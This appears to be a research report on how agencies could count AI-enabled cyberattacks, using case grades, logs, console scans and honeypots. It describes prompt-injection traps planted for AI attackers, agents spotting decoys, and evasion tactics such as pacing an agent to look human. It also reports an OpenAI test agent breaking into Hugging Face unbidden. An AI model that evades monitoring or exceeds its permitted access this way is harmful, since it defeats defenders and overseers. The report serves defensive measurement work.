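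A provider's records are usually the best evidence of which model an attacker used, but malware can also reveal the model. LAMEHUG's requests included the model's name. The VoidLink files are less specific, because Check Point identifies only the assistant, TRAE, which can work with different models.

Finding out who was in charge is harder. Investigators of the Mexican campaign had the operator's instructions, scripts and project folder, and two AI companies had the accounts, yet Dragos still described the adversary as unknown. The Ukrainian team linked LAMEHUG to APT28, a Russian hacking group, with moderate confidence. MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026) reports the attribution without that qualification. In the cloud intrusion, comments in Serbian made Brucato and Clark suspect a Serbian speaker, but if a model wrote the code, it could have written the comments in almost any language.

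### A case definition, as an illustration

The grades below illustrate how an agency might handle such differences in evidence. They aren't an official standard. Every grade also requires evidence of an intrusion or attempted intrusion.

| Grade | Evidence that an AI took part |
|---|---|
| **Suspected** | One indirect sign, such as unusual speed, the style of the code or the name of an AI tool |
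| **Probable** | Several independent signs, including one that a person or an ordinary script would be unlikely to leave; or technical traces of a known agentic offensive framework |
| **Confirmed** | A record of the model's work that investigators can link to this attack: a provider's logs, an agent's files, or malware that contains its requests to a model |

The behavioural signs that the FBI has published for ARTEX would usually make a case probable. They are much better evidence than speed alone, but another program might produce them.

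Under these rules, the cloud intrusion is a probable case of AI-written code. It is only a suspected case of an agent making decisions during an attack, because the invented link is not evidence about who or what made the decisions.

The Mexican campaign is a confirmed case of an agent carrying out several steps, at least at the water utility. But SC Media reports that Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute dismissed the reported breach. Gambit's evidence may well be more reliable than their denials, since victims have reasons to deny a break-in, but a careful agency would grade the evidence for each victim separately.

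The Hugging Face break-in was a probable case on 16 July, when the company's evidence included signs that the intruder was using a framework built for security research. OpenAI's announcement on 21 July made it a confirmed case and changed the AI's classification from an attacker's agent to an agent without an attacker. The agency would need to update the original record, or it might count the break-in twice.

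Adding LAMEHUG and VoidLink gives five cases:

| Case | AI's largest established role | Grade | Model | Who directed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican campaign | Agent carrying out several steps | Confirmed | Claude, and GPT-4.1 for analysis | Unknown |
| Hugging Face | Agent without an attacker's intent | Confirmed | GPT-5.6 Sol and at least one unreleased OpenAI model | OpenAI ran the test; nobody ordered the attack |
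| LAMEHUG | Malware querying a model | Confirmed | Qwen 2.5-Coder | APT28, with moderate confidence |
| Cloud intrusion | Help with code | Probable | Unknown | Unknown |
| VoidLink | Help with code | None, without an attack | Not named | Probably one developer |

An agency could honestly give several different counts of AI-enabled attacks, depending on what it treats as a case. If it counted every event with any sign of AI, it would report five. If it required an attack, it would report four, because Check Point describes how someone built VoidLink but doesn't describe a break-in. Three of those four are confirmed. Only two of the three involve an agent carrying out several steps, and only one of those two had an attacker behind it. If the agency counted victims instead of campaigns, that one case would become nine.

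### Fast scripts and invisible models

An investigator can mistake ordinary automation for AI. Since 2025, self-spreading programs have been moving through npm, a public library of software packages. They steal passwords from each computer they reach and use them to publish more infected packages. Vectra AI's *Five AI attacks, the same three blind spots* classes them as automation "with no model deciding". Their speed rules out a person typing each command, but it doesn't show whether a model or a script is responsible. The Morris worm was also faster than any human operator in 1988.

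Investigators can also make the opposite mistake and miss an AI that left no trace. Even after examining VoidLink closely, Check Point's researchers thought a team had built it until they saw the developer's files. They ask how many other advanced frameworks people have built with AI without leaving such evidence, and nobody knows. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* warns that attackers could also fake the behaviour that investigators rely on, for instance by slowing an agent to a human pace.

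Check Point advises assuming by default that AI helped develop any malware. This is sensible for someone analysing a new sample, who might otherwise overestimate the size of the group behind it. But it would make a count of AI-enabled attacks useless, because every piece of malware would become a case. Knowing that AI helped write the code will probably become less useful to an agency anyway, as more programmers of every kind use AI. The agency would learn more from counting attacks in which a model made decisions during the attack.

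The 2016 Australian census shows how a misleading measurement can lead people to pursue the wrong cause. Egan and Nie write that investigators took months to find the real explanation. The full explanation did take that long, but some answers came much sooner.

On the evening of 9 August 2016, someone flooded the Australian census website with requests for the fourth time that day. The Parliament of Australia's *The conduct of the 2016 census* reports that a monitoring screen then showed a false surge of data leaving the system, and staff feared that an intruder was stealing it. The screen was set up to treat each reading as 60 seconds of traffic, but the attack had made the readings cover varying lengths of time, so several minutes of traffic appeared as one spike. The statistics bureau and its contractor, IBM, established within hours that they had lost no data. A minister publicly called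 the alarm a "false-positive" the next day, according to a transcript from the Australian Treasury (2016).

The website nevertheless stayed closed for almost 43 hours, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *2016 Census Overview*. It took a night to rule out theft and about two months to publish a full account of the failure. That account, the government's review, is dated 13 October and also dealt with the weak protection and a badly configured router. Nobody ever identified the attackers.

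The same kind of error could produce a false sign of AI. If a log groups several minutes of an intruder's commands under one timestamp, the intruder will appear to work impossibly fast.

### When does it matter that an AI was involved?

Whether an AI took part often doesn't matter to an organisation under attack. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, a commentary on the Hugging Face break-in, concludes that "the AI angle doesn't change the fix". It advises isolating anything that runs untrusted code, giving each account only the access it needs, and replacing passwords and keys often. Sophos reaches a similar conclusion about code and emails that a model wrote in advance. Existing defences still apply because they respond to the code or email itself, regardless of who or what wrote it.

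That seems right for most victims, with a few exceptions. Malware like LAMEHUG has to contact a model, and Sophos considers that traffic one of the few reliable ways to detect it. A hospital could look for machines that contact an AI service they have no reason to use. A victim who knows which provider's model is involved can also contact that provider, which may be able to close the attacker's account.

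When Hugging Face tried to analyse its 17,000 log entries with commercial AI models, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The company had to use an open-weight model on its own computers instead, and it now advises others to have one ready. This advice is equally useful to anyone facing a very large number of automated actions, whether an AI or a script produced them.

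The answer matters more to people who make decisions about many attacks. If a criminal had sent the agent into Hugging Face, the police would need to find that person. Since it came from a test, OpenAI had to fix the problem, and it tightened the controls on its research systems. A government that recorded the break-in only as an "AI-enabled attack" could easily restrict customers' access to a model when the problem was how a company tested it.

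AI involvement also affects what investigators can infer about an attacker. They have long treated complex, well-made malware as a sign of a large, well-funded team, and perhaps of a government. VoidLink looked like that kind of project, but it was probably made by one person with an AI programming assistant. An official who doesn't know that an AI wrote the code may mistake a lone developer for a foreign state and respond accordingly.

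## What can logs and internet scans show?

Investigators can rarely read an attacker's files, so they usually rely on the victim's logs. A network log records which machines exchanged data, when, and how much. A login log records who tried to enter which account and whether they succeeded. If the victim rents computers from a cloud company, a cloud log records what each account did there, such as creating a new server. An endpoint log, produced by a small program called a sensor, records what other programs do on one laptop or server.

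The victim usually keeps the network and login logs, the cloud company produces the cloud logs, and endpoint records often go to the security company that sells the sensor. In a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) note that cloud companies can observe an attacker using their services, while network operators see the attack when it reaches their machines.

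Outsiders can count an attack recorded in a log only if someone reports it. Suppose an intruder sends a clinic's website 500 requests in a minute, guessing the names of hidden pages. For outsiders to count this as an AI-enabled attack, the server has to record the requests, and the clinic has to keep the log until someone looks at it. An analyst or a detection rule then has to pick the requests out of the day's ordinary traffic and link them to an AI agent, and the clinic or its security company has to report the case. A security company can count cases across many networks because it can apply the same rules to all its customers. A clinic without a security company may have a complete record of an AI-enabled attack and not know it.

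### Traces of AI, and traces of ARTEX

The FBI's 5 December announcement describes what to look for in these records. Some of the traces are common to AI agents, and others help distinguish ARTEX from other tools. The right-hand column below adds other explanations that an investigator would need to rule out.

| Trace | What the FBI associates it with | What else could leave it |
|---|---|---|
| Very fast decisions | AI agents in general | A script |
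| Rapid changes to requests that failed | AI agents in general | A testing program that tries many variations |
| Use of newly found passwords or keys | AI agents in general | A person, or a self-spreading program |
| Bursts of traffic, including queries to many APIs in quick succession | ARTEX and other frameworks | An ordinary scanning program |
| New account names created within seconds | ARTEX | A script |
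| Files with related names, sometimes numbered in sequence | ARTEX | A script, or a tidy programmer |
| The word "artex" in a request or a file name | ARTEX | Someone imitating ARTEX |

Only the name is specific to one tool. Even that doesn't establish an attack, since hired testers run ARTEX too.

Among the general traits, the way a sender changes a request after it fails is probably the most informative. A simple script works through a fixed list whatever the server replies. If the server rejects a date for being in the wrong format and the next request gives the same date in the right format, the sender has probably used the error message. But an investigator can see this only if the log includes the contents of the requests, and many web logs keep little more than the time, the address and the result. Use of stolen passwords is weaker evidence, since the self-spreading programs in the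 npm library use them without any model.

Speed is the easiest trait to measure, but not all agents are fast. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) compared the timing of requests from six AI agents that browse the web. Claude was fast and consistent, Gemini was slow but evenly paced, and ChatGPT's intervals varied the most. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect AI systems that have escaped human control, interviewed three experts, who all doubted that timing reliably indicates autonomous AI. An agent with no deadline could split a large task into ordinary steps and match human timing without trying to deceive anyone.

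The FBI lists about a hundred internet addresses that attackers have used. Cloud companies reassign addresses, so one that belonged to an attacker in October may belong to an unrelated business in December. The FBI therefore asks organisations to treat the list as a historical record and to look for other evidence before they block anything. An agency that compared the list with new logs could mistake innocent customers for attackers, and would probably make more such mistakes as the list aged.

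Attackers may also change the user agent, a short text that a program uses to identify itself to a website, once they have finished exploring a target. Some insert reassuring words such as "authorized". Finding the word "artex" there is therefore good evidence, but an investigator can conclude little from its absence. The word may appear only in the early part of the log, which an organisation could have deleted by the time it discovers the break-in.

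### Noisy for now

Current attackers often leave plenty of evidence. Martin reports the NCSC's finding that agentic offensive frameworks are noisy and therefore easy to detect. They search exhaustively, which leaves many entries in logs. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) describes an intrusion in which the attacker catalogued more than 110,000 entries in a victim's directory of users and machines.

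The FBI adds that this noise may set off alerts but leaves defenders little time to respond before the attack succeeds, though the logs can help them warn later targets.

The NCSC cautions that future frameworks may be harder to detect if their developers prioritise stealth. Mittelsteadt and colleagues predicted this in May, before ARTEX existed. They expected agents to vary their behaviour, stay below alarm thresholds, and blend in with the AI agents that organisations use for their own administration. Signs of an attack would then be harder to establish and would stop being useful sooner.

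The NCSC's observations so far suggest that many attackers haven't bothered to make their frameworks quiet. But officials learn that a framework is noisy by catching people who use it, so a quiet one would be missing from their evidence. The finding is sound for the frameworks the NCSC has seen, but it can't establish that most AI-enabled attacks are noisy.

### How well does behaviour separate agents from people and scripts?

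Several research groups have tested this under controlled conditions, mostly with agents doing harmless tasks on websites. These tests are relevant to at least one part of an intrusion, because the FBI found scripts on attackers' servers that tested logins using Playwright, a program that controls a web browser automatically.

For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a website and had seven commercial and open-source agents use it to book a flight, shop and post in a forum. Each agent made 1,000 visits, and 56 students made a total of 546 visits doing the same tasks for comparison. The browser's technical details were of limited use because several agents used the same kind of browser, but behaviour was much more distinctive. Some agents pasted whole blocks of text where a person would type, or jumped straight to a button without moving the mouse across the page. A classifier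 trained on such differences detected all seven agents, while the bot detection of Cloudflare, a large internet-services company, detected one.

The 56 students all came from one university, but they did the same tasks as the agents. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) used a thinner human baseline, which the researchers recorded on their own computers. They sent 12 tools, six of them AI agents, to nine websites with various protections against bots. Some agents got past every protection, but the researchers could still tell all six from people and from one another by combining traces from the network connection, the web requests and the browser. Features meant to hide an agent often made it easier to detect, presumably because they produced combinations that no ordinary browser has.

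Telling an agent from a script matters most for counting AI-enabled attacks, but it is harder to test. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues, 2026) compared people, conventional bots, and Claude operating a browser through Playwright. The researchers first trained detectors to sort visits into "human" and "bot", as many commercial products do. Three of the four types of detector classified between 30% and 39% of the agents as human. When the researchers added "agent" as a third category, the detectors identified every agent, even when the agents replayed mouse movements recorded from real people.

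The detectors are probably less able to identify AI agents than these results suggest. Choudhary and colleagues found that the detectors were recognising Playwright rather than any sign of reasoning. Playwright clicks on a page without the stream of small movements that a physical mouse produces. A conventional script that uses Playwright should also lack these movements, but the bots in this experiment were simulated from statistical distributions, so the detectors never had to tell an agent from a real script using the same software. The human data also came from people solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out, while Claude did ten other tasks, so some of the difference between them may come from the tasks.

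Sensitivity alone can mislead. In the same experiment, a detector that used only the straightness of the mouse's path caught 100% of the agents by labelling every visit an agent. Only a third of its alarms were correct, because only a third of the visits in the test were agents, and that share would be lower where agents are rarer.

Website logs record only part of what an intruder does. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) tested a detector that looks for AI agents in records from employees' computers, where staff may install them without permission. It raised no false alarms in nine harmless episodes. Three involved programs that behaved exactly like agents, and five involved ordinary software development. The researchers no longer consider the ninth a fair test because it revealed a real source of false alarms. If a developer sets up a computer to send AI requests through a company gateway, every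 program that runs a command there can look like an agent. A detector that wrongly flags one harmless episode in four would still get through the remaining eight without a mistake about 10% of the time, so the result is encouraging but only weak evidence of how the detector would perform at a company with thousands of computers.

How researchers combine evidence also affects the errors they make. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) classified attempts at AI-security challenges as manual or automated, partly by using language models as judges. At one stage, an attempt counted as automated if any judge saw signs of automation. The researchers acknowledge that their method probably mislabelled some people with a regular working rhythm as automated. They accepted a larger share of wrong "automated" labels in order to miss fewer automated attempts.

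Other studies try to identify the model. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes Trace, which used commands typed on a decoy system to name the correct family of models in 98% of sessions. Trace chose among seven models in a single scenario, and every session came from an AI. *Known By Their Actions* (2026), which distinguishes browsing agents by their actions on a page, likewise assumes that someone has already established that the visitor is automated. Such a system may be useful after an investigator has established that an intruder is an AI agent, but one that must choose among seven models would also assign a model to a human intruder.

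A better test would have people, scripts and agents attack the same network, then ask analysts to sort the logs without knowing who did what. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) came close to this set-up. Ten professionals and seven AI agents looked for weaknesses in a university network of about 8,000 machines. The agents were notable for searching systematically and pursuing several openings at once, both of which ought to show in logs. But the study measured how well the agents could attack and did not test whether a defender could recognise them.

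### Counting consoles from outside

Researchers can also look for the attackers' servers, which doesn't require access to any victim's records. An operator controls ARTEX through a web console hosted on the same server as ARTEX. If the console is open to the internet, a scanner can find it like any other website.

Censys, a company that sells internet scan data, continually scans the internet and records how each machine replies (Durumeric, Clark and colleagues, *Censys*, 2025). Many tools are easy to recognise from these replies. Intruders use AdaptixC2, for example, to control machines they have already broken into. With its default settings, it puts its own name in the header of each reply, so the scanner can identify it without logging in (Censys, *AdaptixC2*, 2026). The scanner may miss it if an operator changes those defaults.

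Censys found 1,465 machines running exposed ARTEX consoles on 5 November, according to *ARTEX* (Lake, 2026). A week later, the FBI cited researchers who had found more than 1,600. The FBI thought total installations were probably much higher, since many would be behind firewalls or on private networks.

The figure of 1,600 depends partly on what researchers choose to count, and it is not necessarily the number of attackers. For AdaptixC2, Censys reports 390 combinations of address and access point on only 217 machines. For ARTEX, the Ukrainian news report *Сотні хакерських ШІ інструментів Artex стали публічно доступними в інтернеті* (Сизов, 2026) gives a separate Censys figure of more than 800 distinct installations that anyone could enter without a password. *Artex AI attack consoles* (Alum, 2026) notes that many of the exposed consoles are on rented servers set up from templates. One person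 can make many copies from a template, so some of the 1,465 machines may have the same operator.

Сизов quotes Silas Cutler, a researcher at Censys, as saying that authorised testers run many of the consoles. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that at least a tenth were on servers with other malicious tools, which would be about 140 machines. Those are more suspicious, although testers use some of the same tools as criminals. A count of consoles can also be lower than the number of attackers, because several could share a console that has no password.

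Researchers also can't infer the number of attacks from the number of consoles. One console might direct a hundred intrusions in a week, while another sits unused after its owner tried it once. A scan shows that someone has installed the software and left it reachable, but not how much they have used it.

ARTEX's developer withdrew the original from GitHub on 8 October, after reports of abuse. Censys found the 1,465 exposed machines four weeks later, so the withdrawal didn't make the tool disappear. Researchers would need comparable scans from before and after that date to learn whether it slowed the spread.

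Exposed consoles can also reveal which AI models attackers use, which a victim's logs usually can't. According to the FBI, ARTEX installations under attackers' control mostly use Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, which are cheap and don't visibly resist requests presented as security testing. This is some of the best available evidence about which models attackers choose, but the pattern may not hold for more careful attackers, whose consoles researchers are less likely to find.

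### Whose attacks end up in the records?

Logs probably have high sensitivity to a noisy framework on a well-monitored network, though none of these studies measured this on real intrusions. Sensitivity is likely much lower when the intruder doesn't need to make noise. The FBI describes attackers who take over the accounts that programs use to communicate with each other, so that their actions blend into normal business. Others enter through a supplier. Intruders who compromised a backup service from the software company ConnectWise gained access to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems. In such a case, a customer's login log may show only a trusted supplier connecting as usual.

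Combining several kinds of record helps, since *Detecting Shadow AI* found that no single kind revealed every agent. Network records, for example, were useless for finding models that ran on the computer itself. An agency can find more attacks by treating evidence from any one source as enough, or be more confident in each by requiring evidence from several. Either approach depends on the victim having kept more than one kind of log.

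Security companies hold the largest collections of these records, but their customers aren't a random sample of victims. An organisation has to buy a sensor, install it and have someone respond to its alerts, so banks are likely to be better represented than small schools. There are also gaps within each customer's network. The FBI reports that ARTEX is good at finding neglected systems, such as old services and supplier portals, which are also the systems organisations are least likely to monitor. In one intrusion, the attacker listed the Windows machines that lacked a sensor from the security company CrowdStrike. If attackers concentrate on such machines, the sensors will miss much of what they do.

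A company can see a great deal of traffic without recognising what is in it. Fayolle and colleagues report that 22.7% of all websites used Cloudflare in May 2026, which gives the company a view of web traffic that few governments could match. But in Wang and colleagues' test, Cloudflare's bot detection recognised only one agent in seven. Those agents were harmless, and Cloudflare may do better against attackers.

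Security companies also have products to sell. *ARTEX and AI Attack Tools* (Lake, 2026), published on Censys' website, argues that threat information from direct internet scanning, which Censys sells, is essential for organisations. The argument may well be right, and the count of consoles is useful whoever pays for it. But a company has little reason to announce that its customers faced few attacks in a given month, so a surveillance system that relied on such announcements would mostly pick up increases.

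Logs are a stable source because computers produce them automatically every day, but the counts that people derive from them are much less stable. If a security company improves its rule for recognising ARTEX, wins a large customer or starts keeping logs for six months instead of one, its count can rise with no change in the number of attacks. If someone renames the tool in a new version, the count can fall. Many versions are already in circulation, including independent copies and a commercial edition called ARTEX PRO. A company could make its figures easier to interpret by publishing the number of machines it monitors and the date of every change to its rules.

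## What do honeypots catch?

A honeypot is a decoy with no legitimate users, so its owner can treat almost every visit as suspicious. The main exceptions are scans of the internet by researchers and companies like Censys. In a company's ordinary logs, an investigator has to distinguish an AI agent from employees, customers, suppliers and the company's own software.

A honeypot's owner also controls the measurement. The owner can keep the number, location and record-keeping of the decoys the same from month to month, whereas a security company's customers change. The owner can also build in a test that only an AI is likely to pass, which no hospital would add to a working server.

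A test of this kind is needed because most of a decoy's visitors are ordinary scripts that try common passwords on every machine they can find. All the visitors are suspicious, but very few are AI agents.

### A test that scripts fail

Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do in the wrong hands, began running such a test in 2024. For *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) started with Cowrie, an existing decoy program that imitates a server people log into through SSH, the standard way to type commands on a distant computer. They made the server look like an old, vulnerable version and ran it at ten internet addresses in various countries. To attract visitors, they gave it domain names that sounded sensitive and listed it on search engines that attackers use to find targets.

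Reworr and Volkov then hid instructions in the text that the server sends back, including its welcome message, the output of common commands and some of its files. One instruction mentions a secret command whose key is the name of the first US president. A script won't act on this, but a language model reads whatever the server returns, and it may take the instruction as part of its task and enter "Washington". Planting text for a model to obey is called prompt injection. If the visitor responds, the server asks what the visitor was originally told to do. This question comes second because, in Reworr and Volkov's own tests, agents revealed their instructions less readily than they ran a harmless command.

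The hidden instruction is meant to rule out scripts, but a person could also read it and play along, so the second test is speed. About 96% of all interactions with the decoys took less than 1.5 seconds, which is too fast for a person to read an unexpected instruction and work out the answer. Palisade calls a visitor that passes the instruction test a "potential" agent, and one that passes both tests a "confirmed" agent.

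Under the illustrative case definition given earlier, a visitor that passed both tests would be only a probable case, because nobody has a record of the model's work. The speed test may also reject real agents. Reworr and Volkov set it using agents based on GPT-4o, but many newer models reason at length before they act, and an agent that reasoned for ten seconds would look like a person.

### One in a million

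In the first few weeks, the honeypots recorded 813,202 attack attempts and 6 potential AI agents. After three months, Reworr and Volkov reported 8,130,731 attempts and 8 potential agents.

The 8 suspected agents almost certainly include the first 6. Palisade Research calls an intermediate figure of 1.7 million interactions the number "to date", which suggests a running total. The security company Dropzone AI later reported 12.4 million attempts and 9 suspected agents since launch, but the total would already have been 14 if the 8 had all been new.

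The most recent figures come from Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, the project's public dashboard, which runs to December 2025.

| Running total | Attempts | Potential agents | Per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First few weeks, 2024 | 813,202 | 6 | 7.4 |
| After three months | 8,130,731 | 8 | 1.0 |
| Later in 2025 | 12.4 million | 9 | 0.7 |
| December 2025 | 16,629,593 | 14 | 0.8 |

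The three-month rate is based on only eight potential agents, so it could easily have been higher or lower by chance. If detections occur independently and at a steady rate, their count follows a Poisson distribution, and a count of 8 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3.5 to 15.8 for the true average. Dividing by 8.13 million attempts gives a range of about 0.4 to 1.9 potential agents per million.

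The assumption looks doubtful, however. After the first 6 potential agents, only 2 more appeared in the next 7.3 million attempts. The rate fell from 7.4 to 0.3 per million, which is too large a drop to plausibly be chance. The dashboard suggests one reason. Its 14 "agents" are 14 attempts from seven internet addresses, three of which made ten of the attempts. A single operator trying out an agent several times could therefore change the rate a lot, so the true uncertainty is wider than 0.4 to 1.9. Only three of the 14 attempts also passed the speed test.

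The rate estimates how often a visitor to these decoys followed a hidden instruction. It does not show that one cyberattack in a million involves AI. The total counts attempts rather than attackers, and a script that guesses passwords makes a huge number of them. One address alone made 156,368. The decoys would also count an attack as an ordinary script if the attacker used a model only to write the script, or if an AI agent ignored the hidden text.

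Still, AI agents were probably very rare among the visitors attacking random SSH servers in late 2024. Even if the decoys had missed nine of every ten agents, the three-month rate would have been only about ten per million. The latest count ends seven months before ARTEX was released, so it can't show whether agents were still rare in 2026.

### When the agent recognises the trap

A later experiment by Pasquini and colleagues, including Reworr, shows that hidden instructions have become a worse test. Agents based on five recent models attacked a decoy containing a well-known hidden instruction to report which model they were. The instruction was of the same type that Palisade had adapted. No agent named its own model in any of the 30 runs. In the 21 runs that the researchers could fairly assess, every agent recognised the text as a prompt injection, and in 12 of those the agent also called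 the machine a honeypot or a trap. One agent ended its report to its operator with a warning for any other AI agent that took the same route.

The researchers had to set aside 20 of the experiment's 60 runs because the agents had looked up the decoy's name on the laboratory's network and found that it contained the word "trap".

The hidden instruction still got the agents to send something to the requested address 27 times, even if it was only an empty message or an invented name. An ordinary script would have sent nothing, so an instruction like this may still reveal that a language model is present, which is what Palisade wanted to know. But it also gives away that the system is a decoy.

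*Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025), a USENIX Security paper, describes 15 techniques grouped into six strategies, most of which do not use prompt injection. They exploit models' biases, their limited memory and the way they break text into pieces. Some techniques hide valuable systems behind misleading information, some plant data that expose an AI when it picks them up, and others trap an agent in a loop. In tests, the defences protected all 11 practice machines. However, they are mainly meant to stop attacks, and the defender may not have identified an agent that is stuck in a loop. Practice machines also have no ordinary visitors, so the tests don't show how often the techniques would raise a false alarm.

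Web decoys have developed similarly. Pasquini and colleagues report that in 2025 another group took over an AI testing agent by putting instructions in a web server's replies. AgentSnare, a 2026 system, instead adds fake files and services as an agent explores, choosing them based on what the agent has already done. It is designed to keep the agent away from the real target, and does not identify the model.

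Pasquini and colleagues designed their own traps to identify the attacker's AI model by requesting that information in exchange for something the attacker wants. One decoy poses as a server that holds passwords for electricity substations. Before it opens a connection, visitors must name the AI model they are using, as if this were a normal technical setting. They must then write several short texts, such as a log entry and a risk assessment, before it releases the passwords. Nothing in the decoy's text tells the agent to abandon its task. In a direct comparison with the hidden instruction, this trap got the model's real name in 14 of 15 runs.

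Agents often give the wrong model name at first, usually that of a model that is no longer available, so the trap rejects those names and prompts the agent again. If the agent never gives a believable name, a classifier compares its writing with samples from known models. Using both methods, the researchers identified the correct model out of 15 in 90% to 92% of runs on two traps.

When the researchers told agents to give a fake name, the agents complied in 92% of runs, and the method's overall accuracy fell to 8% because it accepted any plausible name. The classifier still identified the right model from writing alone 77% of the time. When the researchers ignored names for which they had no writing samples, overall accuracy rose to 79%. However, the test covered only six models, and the classifier had samples from each, so it could not have identified a model outside that set.

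The researchers can also identify the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, from details such as how long it waits before abandoning a slow request. They picked the right harness out of four in 92% of runs, but ARTEX was not one of the four.

A small deployment of these traps on the open internet has recorded real attacks by AI agents, including one using DeepSeek-V4.1 in a harness that the researchers had never tested. This is better evidence that live decoys can still catch agents than any laboratory score. But Pasquini and colleagues call such findings sparse and give no rate to compare with Palisade's.

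The security firm NebuSec has built seven decoys to target ARTEX. David (2026) reports in *ARTEX Honeypots* that six of them got ARTEX to run NebuSec's code inside ARTEX's own software container in 33 of 36 laboratory runs, and the seventh did so in all 8 of its runs. The decoys didn't need hidden instructions. Code running on the attacker's side could reveal far more than a log on the victim's side. But Pasquini and colleagues regard running code on an attacker's machine as a form of hacking back, which limits who can use the method. An agency publishing regular statistics would need a method that is lawful wherever it has decoys.

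### What ordinary decoys saw in October 2026

Most decoys don't test for AI. They record attacks of every kind, and in October 2026 these included an unusually important one, which exploited two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. The flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run commands on a server without a password. Fixes came out on 21 October.

*Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026) says Amazon had evidence of attempts to exploit the bug from 17 October. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) notes that this was four days before the patches. A much smaller set of decoys, described in *PHP2Shell in the wild* (OffSeq, 2026), received its first suspicious request about 16 hours before the patches. Amazon published its finding only on 22 October, when everyone already knew what to look for. The decoys had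 recorded the evidence, but an unfamiliar request in a log can't serve as a warning until someone recognizes it as a likely attack.

The apparent size of the attack depended heavily on who was counting. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* cites a laboratory in Delft whose decoys and other sensors had recorded more than 50,000 attempts by 26 October, from over 600 addresses in 70 countries. *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026), a log from GreyNoise, which runs decoys, lists 209,276 attempts by 28 October. OffSeq saw only nine source addresses in its first 48 hours.

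Attempts were also a very poor guide to successes. OffSeq's decoys only imitate a server, so an attack on them can't succeed. Adel Karimi, of the AI company Perplexity, put real, unpatched copies of PHP online and recorded 35 successful attacks, linking each request to the process it started on the machine. According to SC Media UK, Karimi had deliberately made the set-up easy to attack, so his result showed that the attack could work, but not that it would work on most websites. GreyNoise recorded its first success on 28 October and had seen two by that evening, both from the same address. That is about one success for every 100,000 attempts.

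In those first days, decoys gave more reliable evidence than reports about real victims. Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, a threat-research team, linked an attack on a European government agency to PHP2Shell, but withdrew the statement two days later because it couldn't confirm how the intruder got in. Sophos also retracted a report of a successful attack, according to Greig. Karimi could be more certain because he knew exactly what was running on his decoy machines and nobody else had a legitimate reason to use them.

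The decoys revealed little about who the victims would be. On 28 October, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that attackers had used the flaws to compromise 24 firewalls and enter a network linked to the US government. An attacker looking for firewalls may never touch a decoy that resembles an ordinary website. By 28 October, CISA had confirmed the exploitation and given federal agencies until the Thursday of that week to respond, according to *PHP2Shell flaws exploited* (Constantin, 2026).

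None of these counts shows how many of the attacks involved AI. Greig mentions researchers who traced attempts to botnets, which are networks of hijacked devices running ordinary scripts. Agents may have sent some of the others, but a request that exploits PHP looks much the same whether a person, a script or an agent wrote it. In May, Mittelsteadt and colleagues had urged organisations that already run honeypots to start collecting data on agents. That would probably be cheaper than building a new network, since Pasquini and colleagues designed their traps as separate services that an owner can add to existing decoys. If an intruder who broke in through PHP then had to write a convincing log entry to get further, the owner would have some evidence of whether the intruder was a script, a person or an agent.

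Anyone collecting such figures also has to check what each honeypot is for. Lenhard (2026), in *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network*, describes 14 decoys that posed as badly protected AI servers and received 426,832 requests in four weeks. Visitors mostly checked what the servers offered, for example by asking which models were available. Only about 6% of addresses sent requests for a model to generate anything. The request count therefore measures interest in other people's AI systems, not attacks by AI. Such a decoy could still catch an attacker who tried to run an AI agent on it, and its owner would then see the attacker's instructions, much as an AI provider does.

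### Who stays away

Decoys mainly attract attackers who try every machine they can reach. An intruder who has chosen a particular water utility has no reason to visit an unrelated decoy in another country, so the campaigns against Mexican government bodies and against the 30 organisations in Anthropic's report could have run without touching a public decoy. A rise in agents on decoys would be good evidence that indiscriminate AI-enabled attacks were increasing, but it would not show whether targeted attacks were increasing too. Organisations can put decoys inside their own networks to catch intruders who have targeted them, but those records are private, like their other logs.

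Attackers can also learn to recognise decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite an experiment in which Rouxii, an AI testing agent, correctly identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its instructions listed the usual clues, and in 19% when they didn't. *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* (Chee, 2026) reports that research by the security companies Horizon3 and Ensign InfoSecurity found that AI models often fall for decoys. Both findings could hold if most agents are easy to fool until someone tells them what to look for. Decoys would then keep catching careless operators, such as those who leave an ARTEX console open to the internet, but catch fewer careful ones over time.

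Attackers who try to avoid decoys can make the same two kinds of error as an agency that raises alarms. They can miss a decoy or mistake a real machine for one. An agent that skips every suspicious machine will also skip some real ones, and so lose victims.

Pasquini and colleagues call deception "a depreciating asset" because each trick loses value once it becomes public. To keep making new ones, they have AI agents design a trap, attack it, and say afterwards whether they suspected anything. They then use the replies to improve the next version. The clues that helped Rouxii were signs of well-known decoys that anyone can study, and they would help less against decoys that differed from one another.

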